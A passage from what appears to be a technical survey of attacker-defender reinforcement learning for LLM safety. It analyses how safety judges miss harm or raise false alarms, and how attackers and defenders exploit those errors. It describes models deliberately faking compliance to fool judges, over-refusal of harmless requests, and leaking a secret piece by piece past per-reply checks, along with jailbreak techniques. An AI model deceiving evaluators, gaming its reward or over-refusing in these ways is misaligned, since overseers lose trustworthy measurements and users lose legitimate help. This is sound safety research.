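| Jev's probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| Jev's probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
| WildGuard's probability, run 1 | 8.8% → 0.4% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
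| WildGuard's probability, run 2 | 10.1% → 0.6% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

With Jev's probability as the reward, missed harm, as measured by Qwen3Guard, fell in all 11 runs across the two models, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. Detected harm usually fell faster, so missed harm usually made up a larger share of the harm that remained. In the second run above, the number of harmful replies that Jev confidently passed fell, but their share of all harmful replies rose from 12.5% to 32.1%.

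Converting the same judge's output to a 0 or a 1 reversed the result. Missed harm, as measured by Qwen3Guard, rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Attack success on HarmBench still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have seen an improvement.

The form of the reward probably explains part of this. Suppose Jev gives a harmful answer that it misses a 5% chance of being harmful, and a plain refusal 0.1%. Under the probability reward, the harmful answer scores 0.95 and the refusal scores 0.999, so refusing is still slightly better. Under the 0-or-1 reward, both score 1, and the defender has no reason to prefer the refusal. Lee and colleagues also found that, with the 0-or-1 reward, all eight replies got the same reward in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts. The training method learns from differences within a group,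 so it learned nothing from these groups.

The increase was also uneven across subjects. By Qwen3Guard's count, missed harm on medical and mental-health prompts rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points in the two runs, compared with about 1 point on other prompts. The gpt-oss judge's labels didn't confirm this, and the researchers chose the split after seeing the results. If the difference is real, a modest average increase can hide a large one on particular subjects.

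The WildGuard runs are harder to interpret because the two reference judges give different results. Qwen3Guard's labels show almost no change, while gpt-oss's labels show an increase in both runs, which is significant in one. Most of the replies that account for the increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. If WildGuard also labelled such a reply a refusal in Self-RedTeam, the defender would receive the full +2 on a prompt that the judge had correctly labelled harmful.

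Self-RedTeam uses WildGuard and yes-or-no labels. Lee and colleagues tested each feature separately and found signs in both cases that missed harm was growing, but they didn't test the two together or add a learning attacker. Their results make the problem plausible for Self-RedTeam but don't show that it occurred.

### Have people checked the missed answers?

Lee and colleagues had two annotators label 200 replies from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability. The sample included 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had marked as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for eight of these 60, or 13.3% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 23.3%). The researchers estimate that the automated reference judges overstate missed harm seven- to ninefold.

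The percentages of missed harm in the table are therefore probably much too high. The audit doesn't show whether the changes are real, because it covers only the end of training and leaves out the 0-or-1 and WildGuard runs. The annotators also agreed poorly (kappa 0.21) and never both called the same confidently passed reply harmful. Many of these replies seem borderline, unlike a working phishing email.

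No one seems to have published a human audit of a co-trained defender. Liu and colleagues use other automated judges and benchmarks' preset labels to address the concern about reward hacking, but these don't show how people would rate the replies that WildGuard passed in training.

### Why the defender may never get there

Refusing is easy to learn because chat models already refuse many requests before this training starts, and a short refusal works for almost any harmful prompt. A harmful answer that the judge passes has to contain the harmful material and also be of a kind the judge tends to miss. When Liu and colleagues trained a defender on fixed prompts without an attacker, the judge soon scored it as almost perfectly harmless. Once nearly every reply is a refusal, the defender rarely produces the unusual answers that might get a higher reward.

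*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models that answer questions about images exploited a flawed safety reward mainly by refusing too much. The reward depended only on the form of a reply and strongly favoured refusals. A larger model classed 42.6% of the trained 2-billion-parameter model's outputs as reward hacking, and 48.1% when the inputs were ambiguous. The rate was even higher among replies that earned more reward than the model's earlier ones, which suggests that training had created new failures.

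Yao and colleagues designed the reward to favour refusing, so their result shows that models find the easiest exploit, which need not be harmful. Self-RedTeam partly prevents models from exploiting the reward by refusing, because it penalises refusals of prompts that the judge labels benign, including harmful prompts that it mislabels.

More training doesn't always lead to more misses either. Lee and colleagues trained Llama with a stronger KL penalty in two runs and a higher learning rate in another, all with Jev's probability as the reward. Missed harm, as measured by Qwen3Guard, fell in all three runs. It fell most in the run with the higher learning rate, from 1.91% to 0.77%.

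Short training runs with a strong penalty may therefore produce a defender that refuses where a harmful answer that the judge missed would have earned more. That defender is safer than the policy that the judge scores highest, but because it forgoes some reward, it does not reach the strict equilibrium that Wen and colleagues require.

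## What happens when the attacker is paid for false alarms?

When the game is scored on harm alone and the judge flags a harmless explanation of how to kill a Python process, the attacker earns the same reward as if the defender had written working malware. Training then makes the attacker more likely to ask how to kill a Python process and the defender less likely to answer.

In the game, enough false alarms on one prompt can remove the safety guarantee for all the others, even though a false alarm may seem like the safer kind of mistake.

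### A prompt that the judge always flags

The defender sees each prompt before replying, so it can choose the best reply to each one separately. The attacker does best by sending the prompt whose best reply scores lowest. The average score at equilibrium, called the *value* of the game, is therefore

$$V^* = \min_x \max_y \; r(x, y),$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply and *r* is the judge's score.

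The equilibrium theorem assumes that a refusal never scores below zero, which keeps the value at zero or higher. Now suppose that the judge flags every reply to one prompt, *x*₀, including refusals. Every reply to *x*₀ then scores −1. If the attacker sends *x*₀ in every round, neither player can gain by switching:

- The attacker already holds the average at −1, the lowest possible score.
- The defender gets −1 whatever it writes.

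This attacker is therefore in equilibrium with *any* defender, including one that complies with every malware request. A single prompt that is always flagged is enough to invalidate the guarantee for every other prompt. The theorem's proof relies on the defender being able to raise its average score to zero by always refusing, which fails here because refusing *x*₀ also scores −1.

The earlier bound on true harm, *H*(*x*) ≤ *f* + *M*(*x*), gives the same result. The judge always flags refusals of *x*₀, so *f* is 1, and the bound guarantees only that the harm rate is at most 100%.

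This happens only if the judge flags every reply to *x*₀. If one reply scored zero, the defender could gain by giving it, and the original proof would apply again. Training would still have to find that reply, which could be hard if the judge flags all the usual refusals.

The stricter equilibrium that Wen and colleagues use also avoids the problem, because the defender would still have to refuse the malware request. Only its replies to *x*₀ would be unconstrained.

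Self-RedTeam's rules for rewriting seeds only partly limit the damage. The attacker earns a bonus when its rewrite keeps the seed's classification, even if the rewrite changes the subject. If the judge classes *x*₀ as harmful, the attacker can therefore send *x*₀ in place of every harmful seed it rewrites and collect the bonus each time. In the simplified game with this rule, the guarantee would still hold for prompts classed as benign but not for those classed as harmful, where it is mainly needed. The defender would still face the harmful seeds that the attacker doesn't rewrite, so it would still learn to refuse those plain requests.

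### How much of the guarantee survives under Self-RedTeam's rewards?

Self-RedTeam also rewards the defender for refusing at the right times, so replies to an always-flagged prompt don't all earn the same payoff. Suppose r_harm is 2 and r_refusal is 1. If the judge makes no mistakes, the defender can earn +3 on every prompt by refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones. The value of the game is then +3, the highest possible payoff, so at equilibrium the defender must earn +3 on every prompt.

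A false alarm that the attacker can repeat lowers the value, and with it the payoff that the defender must earn on other prompts. Consider a malware request that the attacker never sends. The defender earns +3 for refusing it and −3 for writing malware that the judge detects. If it writes the malware a share *p* of the time, its average is 3 − 6*p*. The attacker has no reason to send this request as long as that average is at least the value, *v*, so an equilibrium allows

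$$p \le \frac{3 - v}{6}.$$

| Worst prompt available to the attacker | Value of the game | Detected malware allowed on the unsent request |
|---|---|---|
| No repeatable false alarms | +3 | 0% |
| Benign prompt where the judge flags every answer but passes refusals | +1 | up to 33% |
| Prompt where the judge flags every reply | −1 | up to 67% |

The middle row is more realistic. For a prompt asking how to kill a process, the judge might flag every useful explanation but pass a refusal. The defender's best reply is then a needless refusal, which earns +1. The attacker does better by sending this prompt than any prompt on which the defender can earn +3.

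These figures assume the attacker can send any prompt, and they leave out the smaller bonuses. They are upper limits on what an equilibrium permits, so a trained defender could do much better.

### How search finds false alarms

An attacker doesn't need to know anything about the judge to find its mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 harmless replies is

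$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

The number of harmless replies needed for a 95% chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 3 divided by the false alarm rate, or about 3,000 at a rate of 0.1%. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites about 13,000 seeds in a full pass through the training set. If nearly all the defender's replies were harmless, a 0.1% rate would produce about 13 false alarms and a 1% rate about 130. False alarms accumulate in the same way in Best-of-N attacks and inflate their success rate, but a trained attacker can also learn from each one.

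What the attacker can learn depends on the kind of error. If false alarms are random, resending a prompt that caused one has a 1% chance of causing another, so its average reward is no higher than that of any other harmless prompt. If the judge always flags that text, the attacker is rewarded every time it sends the prompt.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model slows this down. Suppose the starting attacker writes an always-flagged prompt once in 1,000 attempts, and that this prompt earns a reward of 1 while every other prompt earns 0. The formula used for the defender's missed answers also applies here, so the attacker's best policy multiplies the odds of the flagged prompt by e^(1/β). With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the prompt's share of attempts rises from 0.1% to about 96%. With Self-RedTeam's β of 0.01, it rises to almost 100%, although a run of 200 steps may end well before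 the attacker reaches that level.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* shows that a penalty on both players also gives the defender exactly one best policy for each prompt, whatever the attacker sends. Its game, AdvGame, therefore has a single equilibrium, and an always-flagged prompt can't make every defender equally good. Such a prompt can still waste the training, because in the example with β at 0.1, only about 43 of every 1,000 prompts would train the defender on other requests.

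Because a judge's precision falls as the defender becomes safer, false alarms also come to make up more of the attacker's income. Suppose the judge detects every harmful reply and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| Attacks that draw out real harm | Share of the attacker's wins that are false alarms |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

Early in training, the attacker's reward comes mostly from real jailbreaks. Once the defender resists nearly all of them, the reward comes mostly from finding the judge's false alarms, even though the judge's error rate hasn't changed.

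### Gibberish and changed subjects

An attacker can also earn rewards for harmless text when the judge is right but the reward rule counts the wrong thing as a win. For a harmful seed, AdvGame's pairwise judge picks the reply that better deflects the request by offering safe information on a related subject. For a benign seed, it picks the more helpful reply.

The simplest zero-sum game would reward the attacker whenever the defender's reply is the worse of the two being compared. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that this makes the attacker's task too easy. If a confusing prompt makes the defender produce gibberish, the reply is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer, so the attacker wins on both kinds of seed. The attacker would learn to confuse the defender instead of tricking it into complying, and the defender would get little practice against real jailbreaks.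 The paper therefore gives the attacker a different objective, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

This argument applies only partly to Self-RedTeam, whose judge labels harm and refusal, not quality. Gibberish is presumably neither harmful nor a refusal. With the weights used above, the attacker gains when the defender answers a harmful prompt with gibberish, because the defender earns +1 instead of the +3 for refusing. The attacker gains nothing on a benign prompt, where gibberish earns the defender the same +3 as a helpful answer.

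A second exploit is for the attacker to change the subject. AdvGame's judge receives the original seed and the defender's reply but not the attacker's rewritten prompt, which is meant to give the attacker fewer ways to manipulate the verdict. Suppose the seed is a question about removing a stain, and the attacker rewrites it as a question about boiling an egg. The defender correctly explains how to boil an egg, but the judge compares that reply with the stain question and labels it a deflection, so the attacker wins. Without AdvGame's separate check that the rewritten prompt is faithful to the seed, the attacker could win this way on every benign seed.

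Self-RedTeam's judge receives the rewritten prompt, so the egg instructions would look like a normal answer. But the attacker wrote that prompt, and alarming wording in it could affect the judge's verdict on a harmless reply.

The class-matching bonus doesn't always keep the attacker faithful to the seeds either. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, its faithfulness fell to about 60%. They took this as a sign that the attacker was winning through unfaithful rewrites instead of finding a broader range of attacks.

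One likely reason is that an attacker rarely wins with a benign seed. Suppose the bonus is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and the other weights are as above. The original Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.4% of the benign prompts in WildJailbreak's adversarial set, so an attacker that kept a benign seed benign would earn about −2 on average. The same model gave harmful replies to 67.5% of the adversarial harmful prompts, so an attacker that turned the seed into a harmful request of that kind would earn about 0, even with the −1 for a mismatch. Its wins would involve harmful replies, so they would not be false alarms, but they would not test whether the defender can tell a suspicious-looking question from a dangerous one.

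### Attacks that win for the wrong reason

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) reports a large gap between two ways of counting wins for attackers trained against GPT-4 Turbo. One scored the replies with OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier of unsafe text. The other used a grader that checked whether the reply met the specific goal assigned to the attacker.

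| What the attacker was rewarded for | Success by the general classifier | Success by the goal-specific grader |
|---|---|---|
| General classifier's score | 96% | 0% |
| The same, plus a bonus for novelty | 69% | 1% |
| Both graders' scores, plus similarity to an example attack | 89% | 15% |

The first two attackers had no incentive to satisfy the second grader, so their low scores are not surprising. The third did, but Beutel and colleagues found that it often optimized for the classifier's score and largely ignored the goal. They averaged the two scores, so a perfect classifier score alone earned half the maximum.

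The gap shows how much an attacker's apparent success can depend on the grader that rewards it. The replies may still have been harmful, because a reply can be harmful without meeting the assigned goal. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker may be counted as successful for finding a weakness in the grader instead of the defender, and they call this an open problem.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, examines individual wins more closely. The researchers trained an attacker against the guardrails of a financial-services system. (This Liu is not the Liu who led the work on Self-RedTeam.) In each round, the attacker writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. For conversational attacks, Opus 4.8, a large language model, scores how well the reply complied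 with the targeted policy. A score below 0.25 out of 1 counts as a break.

In one task, the attacker must hide a given piece of personal information, such as a phone number, in a text so that a detector overlooks it. The attacker could appear to win by leaving the number out or changing a digit, since the detector would be right to find nothing. The bank's system already withholds the reward if a direct search of the text doesn't find the required value.

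A direct search can also miss a number that is present but disguised, so the researchers tested other checkers. On 800 attacker-written examples, an older language-model checker accepted 13.5% of the cases where the number was missing. Jev, the commercial classifier that Lee and colleagues used as a safety judge, accepted 2.5%. A checker that converts the text to an image and reads it back accepted 5.0%. It also rejected 19% of the cases where the number was present, so using it would deny the attacker its reward for many real successes.

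The other problem was that the attacker got credit for breaking the wrong policy. In the researchers' hypothetical example, the attacker wants a chocolate-cake recipe. The reply gives no recipe but reveals a woman's email address and phone number, and the judge records a break. The disclosure may be a serious failure, but it was not the attacker's goal.

To find real cases, Liu and colleagues at the bank looked for wins where Opus's explanation suggested that it had credited the wrong failure. They found 274. One of the researchers checked each against its goal and success criterion and found that none of the attacks had achieved its goal. Jev rejected 223 of the 274 (81.4%).

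That rejection rate may be partly because Jev is stricter in general. On the wider set of replies, it rejected about a third of the breaks that Opus credited. Jev was still much more likely to reject the known false wins, so it seems to have detected many of the errors.

The 274 cases don't show how common such errors are, because the researchers selected wins that already looked suspicious, and only one person reviewed them. As the researchers point out, a judge's mistake is also not necessarily evidence that the attacker learned to exploit it. Showing that would require false wins to become more common during training, compared with an attacker that had not trained against this judge.

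The bank's training method does make such learning plausible. It compares each attack's reward with those of the other attacks on the same goal, subtracting the group's average μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ plus 0.1:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + 0.1}.$$

If a false alarm gives one of 12 attacks a reward of 1 and the other 11 get 0, that attack receives a weight of about +2.4 and each of the others about −0.2. If six of the 12 attacks succeed, each success receives only about +0.8. A lone false alarm on a goal the attacker can't otherwise achieve therefore gets about three times the weight of an ordinary win on a goal that half the attacks achieve. If all 12 attacks receive the same false reward, the method drops the group because there are no differences to learn from.

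### Can an attacker still learn from a judge with many false alarms?

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that it can. Their attacker, DialTree, holds conversations of up to five turns with a fixed target model. It receives the full reward if a small classifier, HarmAug-Guard, flags the target's reply in any turn.

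That classifier wrongly flagged 27.0% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench and 7.2% of those in ToxicChat. Its error rate on replies could be different. If it were 7.2% for each reply and the errors were independent, the attacker would receive the full reward in 31% of harmless five-turn conversations.

The attacker still learned attacks that another judge counted as successful. Guo and colleagues rescored the results with GPT-4o, which had played no part in the rewards, and counted an attack as successful only if the reply got the highest harm score. The average success rate across 12 target models rose from about 37% before reinforcement learning to 81.5% after it. Three of the researchers also rated 132 prompt-reply pairs, and their ratings agreed substantially with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa 0.75).

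These results make it unlikely that the attacker learned mainly to trigger HarmAug-Guard's false alarms. But DialTree trained against a small model that did not improve, so real jailbreaks probably remained easy to find. They become scarcer when the defender also learns. The Commonwealth Bank researchers leave training the attacker and defender together to future work.

### What the defender loses

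The most direct drawback is that the defender learns to refuse harmless requests. The table shows the defender's payoffs for a harmless request when r_harm is 2 and r_refusal is 1.

| Judge's mistakes | Helpful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | +1 |
| Flags the helpful answer | −1 | +1 |
| Labels the prompt harmful | +1 | +3 |
| Both | −3 | +3 |

Either mistake alone makes refusing pay more than helping. (With equal weights, flagging the answer produces a tie.) Refusing is also easy to learn.

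Only one of the judge's two mistakes gives the attacker a reason to keep sending the prompt. If the judge labels a rewritten benign prompt harmful, the attacker loses the bonus for matching the seed's class, and once the defender learns to refuse, the attacker also gets the lowest payoff, −3. If the judge instead flags the helpful answer, the attacker keeps the bonus and gets −1 even after the defender starts refusing. That is better than the −3 it gets when the defender chooses correctly and the judge scores the choice correctly, so the attacker keeps sending the prompt and the defender keeps learning to refuse it needlessly.

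False alarms on refusals can instead discourage the defender from refusing harmful prompts. Self-RedTeam uses each prompt once and compares the defender's reward with the average over the whole batch, not with rewards for other replies to the same prompt. A wrongly flagged refusal therefore counts as worse than average, even if every other reply to that prompt would have scored as badly or worse. Training makes that refusal less likely, and the effect could spread to similar refusals of prompts that really are harmful. If prompts that trigger these false alarms filled the batch, the average reward would fall to match theirs, and the defender would learn almost nothing from those rounds.

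In tests, trained defenders do refuse some harmless prompts, but the rate varies. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that models answered before and after Self-RedTeam training. One set of results comes from Liu and colleagues, who developed Self-RedTeam, and the other comes from the AdvGame paper, which used GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model and prompts | Tests by Self-RedTeam's developers | Tests by the AdvGame researchers |
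|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildJailbreak benign | 98.4% → 93.6% | 98.8% → 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 92.4% → 94.9% | 84.4% → 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak benign | 99.2% → 97.9% | 100% → 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 94.8% → 96.0% | 82.4% → 82.8% |

The Qwen models lost little in either set of tests. AdvGame found a much larger drop for Llama, but it tested its own copy, trained from the published code, so the difference may come from the training run as well as the judge. Despite AdvGame's changes to the attacker's reward, its own Llama defenders also refused more of the WildJailbreak prompts than the original model did.

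Safety training tends to make models refuse more, and none of these comparisons separates that tendency from the effect of false alarms. The tendency can be strong even without an attacker that writes prompts. Liu and colleagues tested a Llama model after latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. The model answered 0.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 92.4%.

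## Would a judge that matched human labels certify safety against real harm?

If a judge agreed with human raters on every reply, then at equilibrium a defender with fixed replies would never write anything the raters would call harmful. But raters only read the replies. They don't send the phishing email or mix the chemicals, and many of them record whether the model tried to comply, not whether its answer would work.

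### Verdicts, labels and harm in the world

The judge's verdict on a reply, the label a human rater would give it and the harm it could do in the world can all differ. So far *h* has stood for the standard that developers want the judge to apply, which in practice they measure with human labels. Let *w* be 1 if a reply gives real help to someone trying to do harm, and 0 otherwise. If raters count any attempt to comply as harmful, as they did in the *Coin Flip* audit, *h* and *w* come apart in both directions:

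| Reply | Rater's label (*h*) | Real help (*w*) |
|---|---|---|
| A working phishing email | Harmful | Yes |
| A poison recipe that lists invented chemicals | Harmful | No |
| An ordinary answer that supplies the missing part of a fraud | Harmless | Yes |
| A refusal | Harmless | No |

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 jailbreak studies and found that their evaluation systems lacked criteria specific to each case. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the reply is relevant to the request and gives detailed, accurate guidance. That standard is closer to *w*, but a rater has to know the subject to apply it.

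The relation between labels and real help has the same form as the earlier one between verdicts and labels. For a prompt *x*, let *W*(*x*) be the share of replies that give real help. Let *U*(*x*) be the share that give real help but that raters label harmless, and *E*(*x*) the share that are empty but that raters label harmful. Then

$$W(x) = H(x) + U(x) - E(x).$$

For example, suppose raters label 40 of 1,000 replies harmful, and 28 of those are useless. Three of the other 960 give real help. Then 4.0 + 0.3 − 2.8 = 1.5% of the replies give real help.

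If the judge matches the raters, *H*(*x*) is zero at an equilibrium with fixed replies. *E*(*x*) is then also zero, because it counts only replies that raters label harmful. Therefore *W*(*x*) = *U*(*x*), which means the remaining harm is exactly the harm that the raters overlook.

### Jailbreaks that produce nothing useful

Most of the published evidence concerns *E*, the replies that look harmful but aren't. One early paper claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, and quoted the start of what looked like bomb instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result and found that the full replies were mostly empty or incoherent.

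They then had five paid raters score 1,361 replies for how fully the attack had succeeded, and compared the median ratings with the scores of existing automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for stock refusal phrases, which counts any reply without one as a success, scored attacks on average 0.48 above the median human rating. A judge based on GPT-4 averaged 0.21 above it, and HarmBench's classifier averaged 0.01 above it.

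The judge that Souly and colleagues built, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero and scores every other reply on how specific and how convincing it is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

This removes gibberish and vague answers, but a wrong answer can also be specific and convincing. Souly and colleagues chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so the raters had an easier task than they would with more dangerous material. For the same reason, a reply with full marks may give a malicious user little that a search engine would not. How much a reply helps therefore depends partly on what the user already has, which neither a rater nor a judge can tell from the text.

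One reason for the empty replies is that jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues tried 37 attacks on a model without safety training and on GPT-4o answering ordinary multiple-choice questions. The models had little reason to refuse in either case, but the attacks that best overcame refusals in other tests tended to lower the quality of the answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless subjects such as school maths, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers. The *jailbreak tax* is the fraction of the original accuracy that disappears, counting only replies that are not refusals:

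$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy before}}.$$

Llama-3.1-70B normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request, reduced that accuracy by 91% (92% in the abstract), so only about 8% of the answers were right. Two other attacks, filling the prompt with examples of compliance and retraining the model to answer, largely preserved its accuracy.

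In another test, Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to be about bombs or smuggling, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training would make it refuse. PAIR and a related attack called TAP each got an answer more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaking reduced the model's accuracy by up to 26%. Unlike Souly and colleagues, they found no clear link between how often an attack got answers and how much it reduced accuracy. They compared eight attacks rather than Souly and colleagues' 37, and left refusals out of their accuracy figures.

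Self-RedTeam's attacker also rewrites requests, so some of the harmful replies it draws out may be poor. But a high tax doesn't make an attack safe. If 8% of answers are right and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 57% chance of getting at least one right answer. Someone who can test the answers, for instance by running a program, could tell which one works.

### Models that fake compliance

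A defender can also give a bad answer on purpose. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying, and pretending to comply by giving a deliberately flawed answer, and many models chose the last option.

With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B faked compliance 19.4% of the time and actually complied 0.9% of the time. If a judge counted both kinds of reply as successful attacks, the measured success rate would be about 20%, more than 20 times the rate of real compliance. The rates varied widely even among models from the same company, and neither reasoning nor the type of training that Panfilov and colleagues compared explained the variation.

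To test whether judges could recognise such decoys, they told each model to write answers that seemed harmful but had flaws that made them safe, removed the refusals, and scored the rest with eight judges. The table gives average scores from four of the judges, where 1 means fully harmful. The StrongREJECT score here comes from GPT-5-mini following that benchmark's rubric.

| Model that wrote the decoys | WildGuard | StrongREJECT | HarmBench classifier | Original Llama Guard |
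|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.983 | 0.958 | 0.996 | 0.760 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.996 | 0.958 | 0.995 | 0.760 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.994 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.868 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.425 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.964 | 0.743 | 0.755 | 0.150 |

More capable models generally wrote decoys that fooled the judges more, although WildGuard gave GPT-5's replies a score of zero. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Llama Guard's lower scores to its tendency to pass too many replies, including truly harmful ones, so those scores don't show that it is the most discerning judge in the table. OpenAI's moderation classifier showed a similar pattern in tests by Souly and colleagues. It gave harmless replies an average score of only 0.019, but it was off by 0.76 on replies that humans considered at least partly harmful.

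The evidence that these answers are harmless is indirect. Panfilov and colleagues used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect an intention to deceive. In three models with 32 billion parameters, the probe marked more than 99% of the decoys as dishonest and fewer than 5% of ordinary replies. As an independent check, they told QwQ-32B to give deceptive answers to the reworded maths problems from *The Jailbreak Tax*. The probe separated right answers from deliberately wrong ones with about 95% accuracy.

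QwQ-32B still solved half of those 170 problems correctly despite the instruction to deceive, possibly because it treated some of them as ordinary maths. The probe is good evidence of an intent to mislead, but an attempt to spoil a set of instructions can still leave most of them usable.

### Neutral words, dangerous content

Labels and verdicts can also miss real help with a harmful task. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested directly, without jailbreak techniques, whether models had dangerous knowledge, could plan harmful tasks and could judge harm reliably. They found that an attack's success rate on a model did not match how much harmful knowledge the model had, and that judges built from language models tend to base their verdicts on toxic language.

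A judge like that would flag a rant about bombs that contains no instructions, and could pass a working procedure written like a textbook. The defender could then lower its judged harm during training by changing its vocabulary. Human raters might make the same mistake on specialist subjects. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people without expertise can't check a chemical recipe from a current frontier model, which makes it hard for them to recognise a decoy or a correct recipe that looks dull.

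### Measurable objectives or a cautious judge?

Some researchers conclude that harmfulness is the wrong thing to score, at least for now. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that current tests combine the question of what a model should refuse with the question of whether an attack can change its behavior. For example, some benchmarks count copyright violations as successful attacks, even though some models were never trained to withhold copyrighted text.

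They propose narrower tasks with clear outcomes. Researchers could test whether a model can be made to use slurs, which are easy to detect, or train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular trigger. A program can check whether a reply contains the key. In an attacker-defender game scored by that program, the verdict is always correct by the game's own standard, and the theorem guarantees that no reply will contain the key.

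They themselves raise the main objection, that progress on tasks with simple objectives may not carry over to real attacks. People discovered without automated search that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models. They therefore propose simple objectives as a supplement to realistic tests.

Someone who prefers to keep scoring harm could reply that the labels don't need to be accurate as long as they err on the side of caution. If raters label every attempt to comply as harmful, including useless ones, and overlook no real help, then *U*(*x*) is zero and

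$$W(x) \le H(x) \le J(x) + M(x).$$

A low judged harm rate and a low miss rate would then limit real harm, even if most of the flagged replies were empty. The measured attack success rate would overstate real harm, perhaps by several times, but a developer could still use it as an upper limit.

This reply works well for decoys. Under cautious labels, the defender is penalized as much for a decoy as for real instructions, so it learns to refuse, which it can always do. A judge that tried to pass decoys would be riskier. In a game scored only on harm, a decoy and a refusal would then both score zero, so the defender would have no reason to stop writing decoys. The judge would have to tell decoys from working instructions, which the judges tested by Panfilov and colleagues could not do.

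The judge must still let refusals pass, or the guarantee could fail. It must also catch dangerous answers written in neutral language. It would catch many of these by flagging every detailed answer to a harmful request, if it recognises that the request is harmful.

### Harm spread over several replies

Caution doesn't prevent harm that comes from a combination of replies. The secret key is a useful example because there is no dispute about what counts as harmful. Suppose the key is an eight-digit code, and the judge flags any reply that contains all of it. An attacker who asks for one digit at a time gets the whole code in eight replies, and the judge passes each one.

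This defender meets the theorem's guarantee. If a flagged reply scores −1 and any other reply scores zero, a defender that gives out single digits but never the whole code scores zero on every prompt. The attacker can't lower that score and the defender can't raise it, so the two are at equilibrium. The defender also passes the stricter test that Wen and colleagues propose, since no reply to any prompt could score higher. The payoff averages scores from separate exchanges, so eight replies that each give out a digit average to zero, the same as eight refusals.

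Limiting what each reply reveals cannot guarantee a limit on what the replies reveal together, even if the judge flags any reply that narrows down the possible codes at all. Such a judge would flag a reply that gives one digit, because that reduces the 100 million possible codes to 10 million. But suppose the defender draws a random eight-digit number in advance. One reply gives this number, and another gives the last eight digits of its sum with the code. Either reply alone leaves every code equally likely, but subtracting the first number from the second gives the code (after adding 100 million if the result is negative).

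In practice, a person preparing a phishing email might ask for a polite reminder to renew an account, then for a summary of how a company addresses its staff, and then for a translation. Each answer is harmless on its own, and many people would have an innocent use for it. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov et al., 2024) is named for this concern, and Panfilov and colleagues cite it for the point that harm depends on context.

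Suppose 10,000 people send the same prompt asking for the renewal reminder, and one of them intends to use it in a scam. The judge sees the same exchange each time, so it has to pass or flag them all. Flagging them would deny 9,999 people an ordinary answer to hinder one. It would also give the attacker a false alarm it could trigger repeatedly.

Longer rounds would help with some of this, because a judge that saw a whole conversation could notice someone collecting the code digit by digit. The multi-turn attacks in X-Teaming are even easier to handle when they end in a reply that is harmful by itself. But a person can start a new conversation for each part, or ask a different model. If another model supplies the missing piece, the harm no longer depends only on this defender's policy, so an equilibrium between one attacker and one defender can't rule it out.

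Training would not discourage the defender from supplying the parts. In Self-RedTeam, the defender would receive full reward for the reminder, the summary and the translation.

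## How can one check that a trained defender's robustness is real?

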